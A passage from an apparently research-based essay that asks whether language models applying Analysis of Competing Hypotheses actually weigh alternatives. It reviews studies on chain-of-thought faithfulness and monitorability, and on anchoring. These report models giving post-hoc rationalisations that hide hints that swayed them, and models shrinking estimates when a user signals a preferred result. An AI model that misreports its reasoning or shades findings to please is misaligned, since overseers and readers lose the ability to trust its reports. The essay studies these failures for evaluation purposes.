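| Yes | Yes | The evidence affects the ratings, and the ratings affect the conclusion |
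| Yes | No | The model uses the evidence but bypasses the table |
| No | Yes | The model follows the table, but its ratings don't respond to the evidence |
| No | No | Something else determines the conclusion |

The problem in the third row is the hardest to spot by reading. If a model picks ratings that suit the hypothesis it already favours, the conclusion does follow from the table, so it looks as if the model reached it by weighing the alternatives.

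Nobody appears to have run either test on an ACH matrix. The closest experiments edited marking rubrics and fact-checking checklists, and others used maths problems, exam questions and medical cases, so applying their results to ACH is an inference by analogy. The tests are also hard to validate because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, nobody can observe faithfulness directly and current measures capture different notions of it. Using several tests with different weaknesses is therefore better than relying on one.

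### Why the order on the page settles nothing

An ACH table normally comes before the conclusion, which makes it look like the source of the conclusion. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe two cases that show why this order can mislead. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts a model's final answer from its activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

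When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four answer options three times. The probe assigned over 90% confidence to one option before the written reasoning began, and that confidence didn't change during any of the three reviews. The written reasoning still looks a lot like ACH, because it considers every option before choosing one.

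The other question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first predicted the correct answer for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38 the model brought up the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer, so this alternative was not decoration even though it came late.

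The final report can mislead in the other direction too, because a model may leave out a rival that did influence it (candidate compression).

### Asking for the answer first

The easiest test is to ask the model for only its conclusion in one session, have it perform ACH in another, and compare the answers. Any difference comes from either the procedure or chance, and repeating both versions several times shows how much the answers vary by chance.

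If the answers agree, the tester learns much less. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared the accuracy of five small models with and without written working on four kinds of two-choice question. When asked whether a statement about history contained an anachronism, Google's Gemma 2 9B got 87.4% right without working and 87.8% with it. Two methods with those accuracies and independent errors would agree on about 78% of the questions just because both are usually right (own arithmetic). So on an easy case, the early and late answers will probably agree whether or not the model used its table.

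On logical deduction, the same model's accuracy rose from 65.4% to 89.6%, so the reasoning must have changed many answers. The test is more informative on hard cases like these, especially when the obvious answer is wrong.

### Cutting the working short

Another test stops the model partway through its written reasoning and asks for an answer. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023, and also inserted mistakes into the reasoning. They found that how much the reasoning influenced the answer varied with the task and the size of the model.

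In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) gave three open models maths, logic and science questions. They cut off the written reasoning after each sentence and measured the model's confidence in the answer it then gave. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, instead of building gradually. Google's Gemma 4 26B often reached this boundary after only 13% to 23% of its reasoning, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took 43% to 68%. These figures leave out many conclusions that the models had reached from the start, because the researchers excluded cases where a model was right without any written reasoning.

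In a good proportion of the maths problems, gpt-oss-20b would have given a different answer if stopped before the boundary, with an average probability of 0.69, but later abandoned it. Its working was about twice as long when this happened as when it didn't. This is some of the best evidence that models can seriously consider an alternative and then reject it.

After the boundary, the models often kept rechecking their answer in language that suggested doubt, but the answer hardly changed. The rechecking may still have been useful, since a check that finds no mistake should leave the answer unchanged. To test whether the later text could affect the answer, Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's working on competition maths problems.

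| Share of numbers altered | Answers unchanged when the numbers came before the boundary | Answers unchanged when they came after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier part clearly matters more, but the comparison is uneven. The first condition removed all the later text, which might have helped the model recover, while the second left the earlier text intact. When half the later numbers were altered, 28% of the answers changed. The researchers' claim that the later steps have "little to no influence" therefore seems too strong.

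Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, scored individual steps. They altered the numbers in one step and measured how far the probability of the model's answer moved, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too:

score = ½ × (size of the change with earlier steps intact + size of the change with earlier steps altered)

The second measurement accounts for steps that look unnecessary only because the earlier text already contains the same information. On a standard set of maths problems, about 35% of the steps written by Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those by Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. Some were checks of the model's own work. Another large model kept most of its accuracy after the lowest-scoring half of its steps was deleted.

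The two studies measure different things, and their findings don't quite match. Zhao and colleagues found influential and decorative steps mixed throughout the working, with later steps scoring higher on average. Scalena and colleagues describe an early decision followed by a long stretch of working that hardly matters. For example, a step that adds nothing new can still change the answer if somebody puts a wrong number in it.

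A tester could stop the model after each row of an ACH matrix and record which hypothesis leads. If the same hypothesis leads from the second of twelve rows onwards, the model may have filled in the other ten for show, or the evidence in the first two may have been decisive. Repeating the test with the rows in a different order would help distinguish these explanations.

### Changing a rating or a piece of evidence

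*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to editing an ACH matrix. Twelve open models filled in an intermediate structure, such as a checklist, and then gave a verdict. In each task, a fixed rule turns the structure into a verdict, so every edit has exactly one correct verdict. To grade a chemistry answer, for example, a model marks six to eight weighted statements as true or false and adds up the weights. The researchers flipped some of the marks and asked for the grade again.

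They did the same with the yes-or-no answers behind a fact-check and with the values in a step-by-step trace of a computer program. A fourth task involved database queries. In this table, the first number is the percentage of verdicts that matched the model's own structure, and the second is the percentage that matched the structure after the edit.

| Model | Chemistry grading | Fact-checking | Program tracing |
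|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 63 / 71 | 72 / 41 | 55 / 35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 85 / 86 | 85 / 60 | 66 / 27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 / 77 | 81 / 74 | 60 / 47 |
| Qwen3 235B | 83 / 83 | 45 / 12 | 74 / 17 |
| Average of all 12 models (own arithmetic) | 63 / 58 | 70 / 55 | 46 / 30 |

The larger models followed an edited rubric well in chemistry grading, where they needed it to work out the grade. They did much worse on program tracing, where a capable model can ignore the trace and compute the result from the code. Fact-checking allows a similar shortcut, since the models gave the right verdict 82% of the time on average without a checklist. ACH is probably more like fact-checking than chemistry grading, because a model can judge from the reports alone who leaked the files.

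The models were generally more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that fixed an error. An analyst who corrects a wrong rating in a model's table and asks for a new conclusion may therefore be making the kind of edit the model is less likely to follow.

Telling the models to treat the checklist as authoritative didn't reliably help. For Qwen3 8B, the share of cases in which the verdict matched the checklist both before and after the edit rose from 52% to 63% in chemistry, but fell from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. Training the model to follow edits raised the chemistry share to 73%. In fact-checking, the training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% but left the share about where it was, at 29%, so a model can become much more accurate without depending more on its checklist.

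Having software compute the verdict worked best, reducing the loss caused by the edits to below 3 percentage points in most combinations of model and task. This supports designing programs so that a model rates the cells and code ranks the hypotheses. But this design only ensures that the conclusion follows from the ratings, and a model can still enter ratings that fit the hypothesis it already favours.

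Somov and colleagues turned off the Qwen3 models' written reasoning and tested no closed models, so current systems may behave differently. A deeper objection is that if someone changes a correct checklist entry to a false one, a model that ignores the change is unfaithful to the checklist but may be right about the world. Cox and colleagues note this conflict between faithfulness and correctness. Changing the evidence instead avoids the conflict, because the model can then fill in a table that agrees with what it has read.

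#### When the edit itself creates the dependence

Editing a model's working can also make the original working look more important than it was. When Cox and colleagues replaced the working with three dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they instead supplied working that argued for the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on anachronisms, the task where working contributed least to accuracy. The models followed misleading working even though they didn't need any working to answer. Likewise, a conclusion that changes when an analyst edits the matrix may not have depended on the original matrix at all.

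The effect of changing a model's reasoning also depends on how settled its choice already is. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gave AI agents pieces of reasoning from a different decision. This changed their preferred action less when they were already confident in it (a rank correlation of -0.42). An edit late in an ACH exercise may therefore fail to change the model's conclusion because the model has already committed to it, even if the same evidence would have mattered earlier.

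#### Changing the evidence behind a list of diagnoses

*Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) comes close to ACH in another way. It removes or rewrites one kind of evidence, keeps the rest of the case fixed and has the model score the same candidate diagnoses again. In one case of myasthenia gravis, a muscle-weakening disease, the family history named the disease. Removing that history lowered the margin for the diagnosis by 9.50 in a Qwen model, which still ranked myasthenia gravis first. In BioMistral the margin fell by 6.13, enough to change the leading diagnosis.

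The family history changed the Qwen model's score more than BioMistral's, but a tester who recorded only the winning hypothesis would have concluded that it had no effect on Qwen. The scores of all the hypotheses are therefore worth keeping, although the two models' margins may not be on comparable scales.

#### The dependence rate

A simple way to summarise these tests is the dependence rate:

dependence rate = edits that reversed the model's conclusion / edits that should have reversed it

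In an invented example, a tester makes 40 edits that should each reverse the ranking, and 14 of them reverse the model's conclusion. The dependence rate is 14/40, or 35%. With only 40 edits, the 95% interval runs from roughly 22% to 50%.

Like the test of a devil's advocate, this test needs a control. The tester could also make 40 edits that shouldn't change the conclusion, such as rewording an item with no diagnosticity. If 10 of those edits reverse the conclusion, much of the 35% is probably instability, but if only one does, most of it reflects real dependence on the matrix.

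The tester must also choose a scoring rule before making any edits, because an edit can reverse the ranking of hypotheses under Bayes' theorem without changing the inconsistency count. A model that kept its conclusion after such an edit would fail the test under Bayes' theorem but pass it under the inconsistency count.

The rate also doesn't measure how far the model moved. *EDIT* (2026), which concerns models that grade exam answers, divides the change in the model's mark by the change that an edited marking scheme implies. A result of 1 means the mark moved as far as it should have. In the leaked-files example, the new building records should raise the probability of A by about 40 percentage points, so a model that raised it by 8 would score 0.2. A model that lowered it by 8 would get the same score, so the tester has to check the direction separately.

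### Planting a hint

A hint test adds something that shouldn't affect the model's answer, unlike the changes made in the tests so far, and checks whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. Models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern.

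Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether models that write out long reasoning mention hints that changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

*Lie to Me* (2026) uses two rates that are easy to confuse:

- influence rate = answers that switched to the hinted option / all answers given with a hint
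- faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose working acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

A model can be influenced rarely and still conceal the influence every time. An analyst needs to know how often the model is influenced, which shows how often there is something to disclose, and how often it conceals that influence.

Whether an analyst can detect a hint's influence also depends on which text they see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced, from 12 open reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its working but not in the visible answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged it in neither. Someone who received only the finished answer, as readers of ACH reports usually do, would therefore have missed the hint in about two thirds of cases.

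An explanation that omits a hint isn't necessarily false, because every explanation leaves something out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that many of these omissions occur because the model doesn't put all of its reasoning into words. Sampling more explanations made it much more likely that at least one mentioned a professor's suggestion, but hardly more likely that one mentioned a hint hidden in the question's metadata. The automatic judge used to detect mentions had a precision of only 36% and a recall of 31%, though the researchers report that this didn't change their findings.

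Models also rationalise without a planted hint. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes gave the same answer to both and justified each separately.

#### Choosing from a list

Two audits are closer to ACH because the models had to choose from several listed options and explain their choice. The researchers varied the options so they could compare the models' stated reasons with what influenced their choices.

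| What the models chose | Feature | Share of the measured influence | Share of reasons that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Position in the list | 4.1% | At most 0.7% |
| Hotel | Brand | 2.0% | Up to 55%, depending on the model |
| Physician | Position in the list | 8.2% | At most 4% |
| Physician | Gender, as suggested by the name | 3.0% | At most 0.03% |

The stated reasons had some value. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), the features that models mentioned most were broadly the ones that mattered most, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. But the explanations alone would not have revealed the effect of list position in either that audit or *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026). An ACH matrix also has an order. If the first column gets an advantage, no cell will show it, but reordering the columns and repeating the exercise might.

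However, a hint test shows only whether a model's explanation discloses an influence. The explanation can acknowledge a hint even if the model weighed none of the alternatives.

### Reading the answer from inside the model

Probes offer a way to look for a conclusion before the model writes anything. Cox and colleagues trained them on activations from the last token before the working. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random case that the model will answer "yes" than to a random case that it will answer "no". A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

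| Type of question | Gain in accuracy from written working, in percentage points | AUC before the working |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of social behaviour | -1.2 | 0.996 |
| Anachronisms | +0.4 | 0.999 |
| Plausibility of statements about sport | +11.2 | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | +24.2 | 0.878 |

On the first two tasks, the model's answer was almost perfectly predictable before it wrote any reasoning. The answer was less predictable on tasks where the reasoning helped more.

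To test whether the early signal causes the answer or only predicts it, Cox and colleagues also steered the models by shifting their activations in the direction that the probe associated with one answer. This flipped answers more often than equally large shifts in unrelated directions did. The written reasoning often changed to match. In one example, a steered model claimed that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player, which supported its new answer.

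Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found a similar pattern in decisions about whether to use a software tool. Before the reasoning began, their probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. Strong steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool could set the volume. Without steering, the model correctly explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

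These examples show that a model can write a justification for a conclusion someone imposed on it. They don't show how often a model reaches an ordinary conclusion first and justifies it afterwards, and choosing between two options is much simpler than ranking five hypotheses.

#### What a probe may really be reading

A successful probe is also easy to misinterpret. Before a model names a candidate, its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name, whether or not that candidate is its final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. They trained two probes on Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before it first named a wrong candidate, one to predict that name and the other to predict the final answer. The first was right 97% of the time and the second 22%, compared with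 19% for guessing.

A probe that seems to detect which hypothesis a model favours may only detect which one the model will mention next. This is a serious problem when the model is filling in an ACH matrix, because it names the hypotheses repeatedly.

Han and colleagues also report a counterexample. When Qwen3-8B answered exam questions, its final answer was far easier to read with a probe than the next option was, and was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. The model, task and type of probe all differed from the first experiment, so they can't tell which of these changes caused the different result.

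When a probe can first read the answer also varies. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through three quarters of the reasoning, about what could be predicted from the text alone, and reached 0.976 only at the end. The model may have reached its answer late, but a probe at the end can also pick up what the model has just written. When a probe finds nothing, the information may still be there in a form the probe can't read.

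### When a model cannot do without the working

Some researchers argue that written reasoning is more trustworthy when a model needs it to do the task. Cox and colleagues' results fit this view, since answers were hardest to predict in advance where written reasoning helped most. Boppana and colleagues found the same pattern in much larger models. They compared how quickly a probe could identify the final answer with how quickly another language model could do so from the written reasoning alone. A difference near 0 means that the two could identify the answer about equally quickly.

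For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on a broad set of exam questions that mainly test recall, but only 0.012 on graduate-level science questions that require several steps. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227. On the recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was about half as likely per step to backtrack or reconsider when the probe's confidence stayed high from start to finish. Expressions of doubt were therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when a model voiced doubt and when its internal answer shifted.

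*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested the idea on 11 models, using hints that took some calculation to decode. A model that has to write out the calculation to use such a hint can't easily hide that it used it. Reassuringly, the models also tended to write out the decoding when they didn't need to, which the necessity argument alone wouldn't predict. However, nobody had told them to conceal anything.

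I think the argument is sound, but it applies to only part of ACH. A model may well need to write out its reasoning to keep track of 12 items and 5 hypotheses. But it can form an overall impression of who is responsible without doing so, and a strong enough impression can determine the ratings. Somov and colleagues' models depended on the rubric when they had to add up a grade, but depended much less on the checklist when they could judge a claim directly.

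Whether a matrix is necessary depends on the model as much as on the question. On the same exam questions, Boppana and colleagues could read the final answer earlier in larger DeepSeek models than in smaller ones. A weaker model may need a matrix to reach its conclusion when its successor does not, so a dependence rate measured on one model can't be carried over to the next.

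## Does the technique reveal anchoring or hide it?

A model that bases its conclusion strictly on its matrix can still be anchored if an early suggestion influenced the ratings. Whether ACH reduces anchoring is therefore a separate question from whether a reader could detect anchoring in the finished matrix.

Supporters of structured analytic techniques expect them to reduce anchoring in both human analysts and language models. *SATs for LLM Agentic Systems*, a page in an online wiki on the subject, calls the two problems "structurally identical". An analyst with a favourite theory filters incoming information, and the wording of a prompt affects everything a model writes after it. On this view, a written procedure that restrains the analyst should also restrain the model. Zhong and colleagues share this expectation in their list of techniques for HypoArena, where they credit ACH with guarding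 against confirmation bias and what-if analysis with breaking "analytical anchoring".

The best argument on this side applies only to models. A developer can open a new session in which the director's theory never appeared, while an analyst who has heard the theory can't forget it. The wiki page recommends separate sessions for much the same reason, but says that nobody has formally measured how much the techniques reduce bias in models.

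Critics reply that an anchored model will produce anchored ratings, because the same suggestion is still in its input when it fills in the table. No step of ACH separates the influence of the evidence from that of the suggestion. The table may even do harm, because readers who would probably question a bare "65%" may assume that 60 ratings explain where it came from. New sessions help only if the developer can remove the suggestion, which is difficult when it is part of the question ("Did this employee leak the files?") or the evidence.

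### How an anchor gets into the matrix

The leaked-files case shows how small a change can shift the result. Suppose the prompt mentions that the head of security suspects the employee. With the original probabilities, and with the colleagues' three reports counted as one because they turned out to be the same story, the employee is 21% likely to be the culprit. Each row below changes one choice to favor the suspicion and keeps the others the same. All the numbers are invented.

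| Step | What the anchored model does | Probability that the employee did it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 21% |
| Listing the rivals | Names an outside hacker as the only rival and forgets the other employees, who held 40 of the 50 percentage points that "someone else" started with | 57% |
| Choosing the evidence | Leaves out the building records | 62% |
| Rating doubtful cells | Reasons that people sometimes leave by an unmonitored door, and raises the probability of the building records from 0.1 to 0.2 | 35% |
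| Weighting the evidence | Counts the repeated story as three separate reports | 41% |

None of these choices involves a false statement, and an analyst could defend most of them. In the scoring example, the last two together were enough to put the employee ahead. The omissions do the most damage here and are the hardest to notice, because a reader can see the 0.2 and dispute it, but nothing in the table shows that the other employees and the building records were left out.

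An early distortion also affects later steps. If the tool collects evidence separately for each hypothesis, as Roberts's does, it will never search for evidence about a hypothesis that anchoring kept off the list.

### How strongly anchors pull current models

Researchers have measured anchoring in language models for several years. In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues included it in BiasBuster, an early set of tests of models' decisions. More recent experiments have produced different results about how serious the problem is, partly because they test different kinds of questions.

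Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models from four families 30 management problems, five of them about anchoring. Each problem came in two versions, with and without the feature that biases people, and the models chose from a numbered scale. The score was

score = (average choice with the anchor - average choice without it) / (number of options - 1)

with a positive sign for movement in the direction expected of people. Anchoring averaged 0.163 (95% interval 0.111 to 0.215), or about 1.6 steps on an 11-option scale. It appeared in every model, with scores from 0.11 to 0.20.

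Anchoring was the only one of six biases that ran in the human direction. When a problem described the same options as gains or as losses, the models reliably moved the opposite way from people. Confirmation bias averaged -0.139 and was negative, the opposite of the human direction, in all seven models, although five problems per bias are too few to establish that result. A procedure that makes people look harder for disconfirming evidence could therefore push a model further in a direction it already leans. The models in the number-guessing games did favour confirming tests, so the direction evidently depends on the task. A developer can't assume that a model needs the same correction as an analyst.

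Anchoring depends a great deal on what the model already knows. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on general-knowledge questions and on questions about invented quantities. On an index where 0 means the anchor has no effect and 1 means the model more or less repeats it, the median was 0.000 for the general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 for those about invented quantities.

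The researchers note that repeating the anchor may be rational in the second case, because no other information is available. People usually fall between these extremes, relying partly on an anchor when they partly know the answer. Intelligence questions also have partly known answers, but the experiment included no questions of that kind.

It is also unclear whether written reasoning helps. Kraishan found no reliable fall in bias as models reasoned for longer, but the range tested was narrow. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens of reasoning on average whatever limit the researcher requested, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620, so the effect of tens of thousands of tokens remains untested in this experiment. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate prices with sellers instructed to use anchoring, and concluded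 that reasoning models were less prone to it. The results may differ because a high opening price is easier to recognise as a tactic than a stray number in a management problem, but neither experiment tested this.

### Telling the model to look again

Psychologists often counter anchoring in people by asking them to "consider the opposite", or list reasons why the suggested answer might be wrong. This is the simplest technique related to ACH. There is little evidence on close equivalents for models, and it isn't very encouraging.

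*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) notes that in earlier work on models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, chain-of-thought prompting and instructions to ignore the anchor had limited success and did not remove anchoring. Kraishan added one line asking the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five problems, but by an average of only 0.015, or 9% of the effect (p = 0.057).

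Models told to disregard information can also overcorrect. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, told models how a situation had turned out and asked how likely that outcome had looked beforehand. Telling them to disregard the outcome reduced its influence by 3.9 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.9 in Gemini 3.8 Flash at its higher setting. But both models then rated the outcome as slightly less likely than when they hadn't been told it, and Jhang doesn't claim to know why.

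#### Five estimates instead of one

Jhang's anchoring experiment comes closest to testing the effect of written alternatives. It used 50 questions with known numerical answers. Before some of them, the model saw a number 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low, described as the output of an unrelated random-number generator. The model then gave either a single estimate or five estimates with weights, which the researcher averaged. The index of anchoring was

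index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) - ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) - ln(low anchor)]

The table shows in brackets the typical ratio between a model's estimates after the high and the low number, which I calculated from the index.

| Model | One estimate | Five weighted estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.946 (2.15 times as high) | 0.338 (1.32 times as high) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.039 (1.03 times as high) | 0.197 (1.17 times as high) |

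The same request reduced anchoring by almost two thirds in one model and introduced some in another that had shown hardly any. These are descriptive averages, and Jhang draws no firm conclusion about either model. The random numbers had little effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a GPT-6.1 model when they gave one estimate. For the GPT model, this is weak evidence of resistance to anchoring, because a preliminary check showed that it could already give many of the answers.

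In a follow-up experiment, asking for weights along with the five estimates widened the gap between answers to positively and negatively worded versions of the same problem by 3.9 percentage points. When Jhang averaged those estimates with and without their weights, the gap changed by less than 0.1 points, so the request itself had altered the estimates. Adding a score column to an ACH prompt may likewise change what the model writes in the other columns, for better or worse.

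### When the user wants a particular answer

A user can also influence a model by saying which result they would welcome. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested this on a multi-step task with a known answer. They simulated 60 months of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. Prices rose gradually in three of six departments, and the true average rise at the end was 4.17%. A sound but simpler analysis that pooled all the departments and months would find about 2%.

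Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI analysed the data by writing and running code. The neutral prompt asked them to determine the effect of a merger on prices. The other two prompts began "I want to show" and named the desired result, either that hospitals raise prices after a merger or that they do not. The models also analysed a second version of the data, with the hospitals relabelled as shops, giving 2,160 responses in total.

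Allen and Peterson measured correctness by how close a model's neutral estimates came to the truth in each department. For stability, they calculated

compliance = (neutral estimate - estimate when the user wants no effect) / neutral estimate

for each department and averaged the results. A model that reported a 2% rise under the neutral prompt and 0.5% under pressure would have a compliance of 0.75 (an invented example).

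The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt often gave way most under pressure. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects when the user wanted no effect. Pressure sometimes changed the choice of method too, and scores on a nine-point scale covering both method and results fell. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model which knows more defensible ways to analyse the data has more ways to reach the desired result. The same could be true of a matrix of competing hypotheses, since a capable model can think of more reasons why awkward evidence doesn't count against the favoured hypothesis.

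Part of the trade-off may come from how stability is measured. If a model wrongly finds no effect under the neutral prompt, its answer doesn't have to change when the user asks for a finding of no effect, so the error can make the model look stable.

It is also fair to object that "I want to show" followed by "use the attached dataset to show this effect" is close to an order, and that a model that obeys it may be acting as an advocate, not misreading the data. Allen and Peterson answer that a helpful model could present its findings kindly, but the estimate should stay the same. They are right about any report that claims to give an estimate. Whether the shift is obedience or bias, the reader has the same problem, because the finished report contains the regression table but usually not the prompt.

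This experiment is the best evidence for the critics so far. A remark about what the user wanted influenced the conclusion, even though the analysis was long, technical and orderly. But none of the models used ACH, so the experiment can't show whether listing the opposite result as a rival hypothesis would have helped.

### When every item of evidence is true

The evidence file itself can also contain an anchor. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), Hu, He and colleagues selected and arranged true statements about six news events to suggest a rumour without asserting it. In one case, posts about a siege in a Sydney café mentioned hostages and, separately, a count of 13 people, and models concluded that there were 13 hostages.

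Across 1,090 rumours, 12 of the 14 models accepted the suggested claim more than 65% of the time. The lowest rate was 42%, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Using more models didn't solve the problem. Groups of models still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours when five runs voted, and 58% to 70% when another model reviewed their reports together with the original posts. All of them saw the same selection, so their agreement added no independent evidence.

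The prompting comparison covered only direct answers and step-by-step reasoning, for two small models and one event. Step-by-step reasoning raised acceptance from 67.8% to 70.9% in one model and from 74.9% to 81.7% in the other. No condition included an instruction to list alternative explanations.

ACH ought to help in this case. If the model added a column for "13 is the number of everyone in the café, including staff who got out", the count would fit both hypotheses and so would not be diagnostic. But the model would have to think of that column, and the posts were arranged to make it seem unnecessary.

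Hu and colleagues tested a related remedy. A monitor checked whether any single post directly established the claim. If none did, the model received a warning and could answer "uncertain" as well as true or false. The share of correct decisions rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points, depending on the model and the version of the posts.

Much of the gain could be general caution. Two thirds of the test claims were rumours, and "uncertain" counted as correct for all of them, so a model that never accepted any claim would have scored 66% (own arithmetic). With the warning, the four models scored between 68% and 77% on the version with fictional names, and each scored lower on the version with real names.

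### The experiment that would decide it

These studies leave open whether ACH reduces anchoring in a model. Testing this requires four conditions, which combine a neutral or anchored prompt with a direct answer or ACH. The figures in this invented example are the average probability that a model assigns to the hypothesis suggested by the anchored prompt.

| | Neutral prompt | Anchored prompt | Shift |
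|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
| ACH | 42% | 62% | 20 points |

Without ACH, the anchored answer is 65 and the neutral answer is 40, a gap of 25 points. With ACH, the answers are 62 and 42, a gap of 20 points, so the technique removes 5 points of the anchoring effect. Measuring this reduction requires all four conditions. Comparing only the two anchored answers would put the benefit at 3 points, because ACH also raised the neutral answer by 2.

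Both sides could cite this result. The model is less anchored, as supporters predict, but a reader now sees its answer of 62% below a full matrix. Suppose a reader who starts at 40% would move halfway towards a bare answer of 65%, ending at 52.5%. If the matrix persuades the same reader to move four fifths of the way to 62%, they end at 57.6%. The technique would then have reduced the model's anchoring but increased the reader's error. An experiment that recorded only the model's answers would miss this laundering, which can happen even if nobody intends it.

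Some precautions would make the test fair:

- The anchor should carry no information, as with Jhang's random numbers. A model that takes some account of an informed superior's opinion isn't necessarily making a mistake.
- Another group of runs should write free reasoning of the same length as the matrix, in case any long text has the same effect.
- The questions need known answers, and some runs should include new evidence that ought to change the conclusion. A procedure that made the model answer 50% to everything would eliminate anchoring completely.

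No published study appears to have this design. Jhang varies the anchor and the form of the answer independently, but giving five estimates of a quantity is different from testing rival explanations against evidence. Allen and Peterson vary the framing but not the procedure.

#### Finding the step where the anchor entered

The same set-up can locate the 20 points that remain. The tester reruns one step in a new session without the anchor, puts the result into the anchored run and lets that run finish the later steps. Continuing the invented example:

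| Step rerun without the anchor | Final answer | Points removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0 |
| Listing the hypotheses | 60% | 2 |
| Choosing the evidence | 57% | 5 |
| Rating the cells | 51% | 11 |
| Weighting and ranking | 62% | 0 |
| All four | 42% | 20 |

Most of the anchoring here came through the ratings, so a developer should first try having the model rate the cells in sessions that never contain the suggestion. Using software to do the ranking would not help.

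The single steps add up to 18 points, not 20, because steps can interact. For example, neutral ratings help less if an anchored session chose the rows. Rerunning a step will also change the answer somewhat by chance, so the tester should also rerun each step with the anchor still present, for comparison.

### When a matrix gives the anchor away

A single matrix can expose anchoring if its cells contradict the stated conclusion. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark in which new information strengthens or weakens a hypothesis, describes the pattern: a model can correctly recognise that an update weakens the hypothesis and still not revise its answer. The benchmark measures this resistance as

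bias gap = accuracy when the update fits the current answer - accuracy when it goes against it

In an ACH matrix, such a model would enter several minuses under the hypothesis it favours and still choose it. A reviewer can then see that the table didn't produce the conclusion, as with the British analysts whose conclusions didn't match their matrices. The mismatch doesn't prove anchoring, because the model may have made an arithmetic error or used something it left out of the table.

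When software computes the ranking, the conclusion always agrees with the cells, so this warning sign disappears. A developer can keep it by having the model also state its own conclusion and comparing that with the computed one.

If the cells and the conclusion agree, a reader needs a second matrix made without the anchor to check for anchoring. Suppose the building records count against the employee in 9 of 10 neutral runs but in only 4 of 10 anchored ones (invented figures). That difference points to a specific judgement that the suggestion may have changed, which two direct answers of 40% and 65% could not do. ACH has an advantage over an unstructured answer here because it divides the judgement into parts that can be compared.

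A matrix of 12 items and 5 hypotheses has 60 cells, so at the usual 5% threshold the comparison would show a difference in about three of them by chance alone. Even a difference of 9 of 10 runs versus 4 of 10 doesn't quite reach that threshold. A tester who finds one interesting cell should therefore repeat the comparison on new runs before attributing the difference to the anchor.

The comparison should also cover the rows and columns, since omissions did the most damage in the leaked-files example. If only the neutral runs list the other employees, all the shared cells could have the same ratings while the conclusions differ widely. And if the anchor is in the selection of evidence, as it was for Hu and colleagues' models, a neutral prompt won't remove it. Both matrices will contain the 13 people in the café, with the same ratings, until someone draws a different set of reports from the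 sources.

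## Procedures that let a reviewer check the weighing

A reviewer can detect anchoring by comparing a matrix made with the suggestion to one made without it, but seldom has both. Usually the reviewer gets only the finished report, without the prompts, the other runs or the hypotheses the model dropped. Official standards for intelligence analysis apply mainly to that report.

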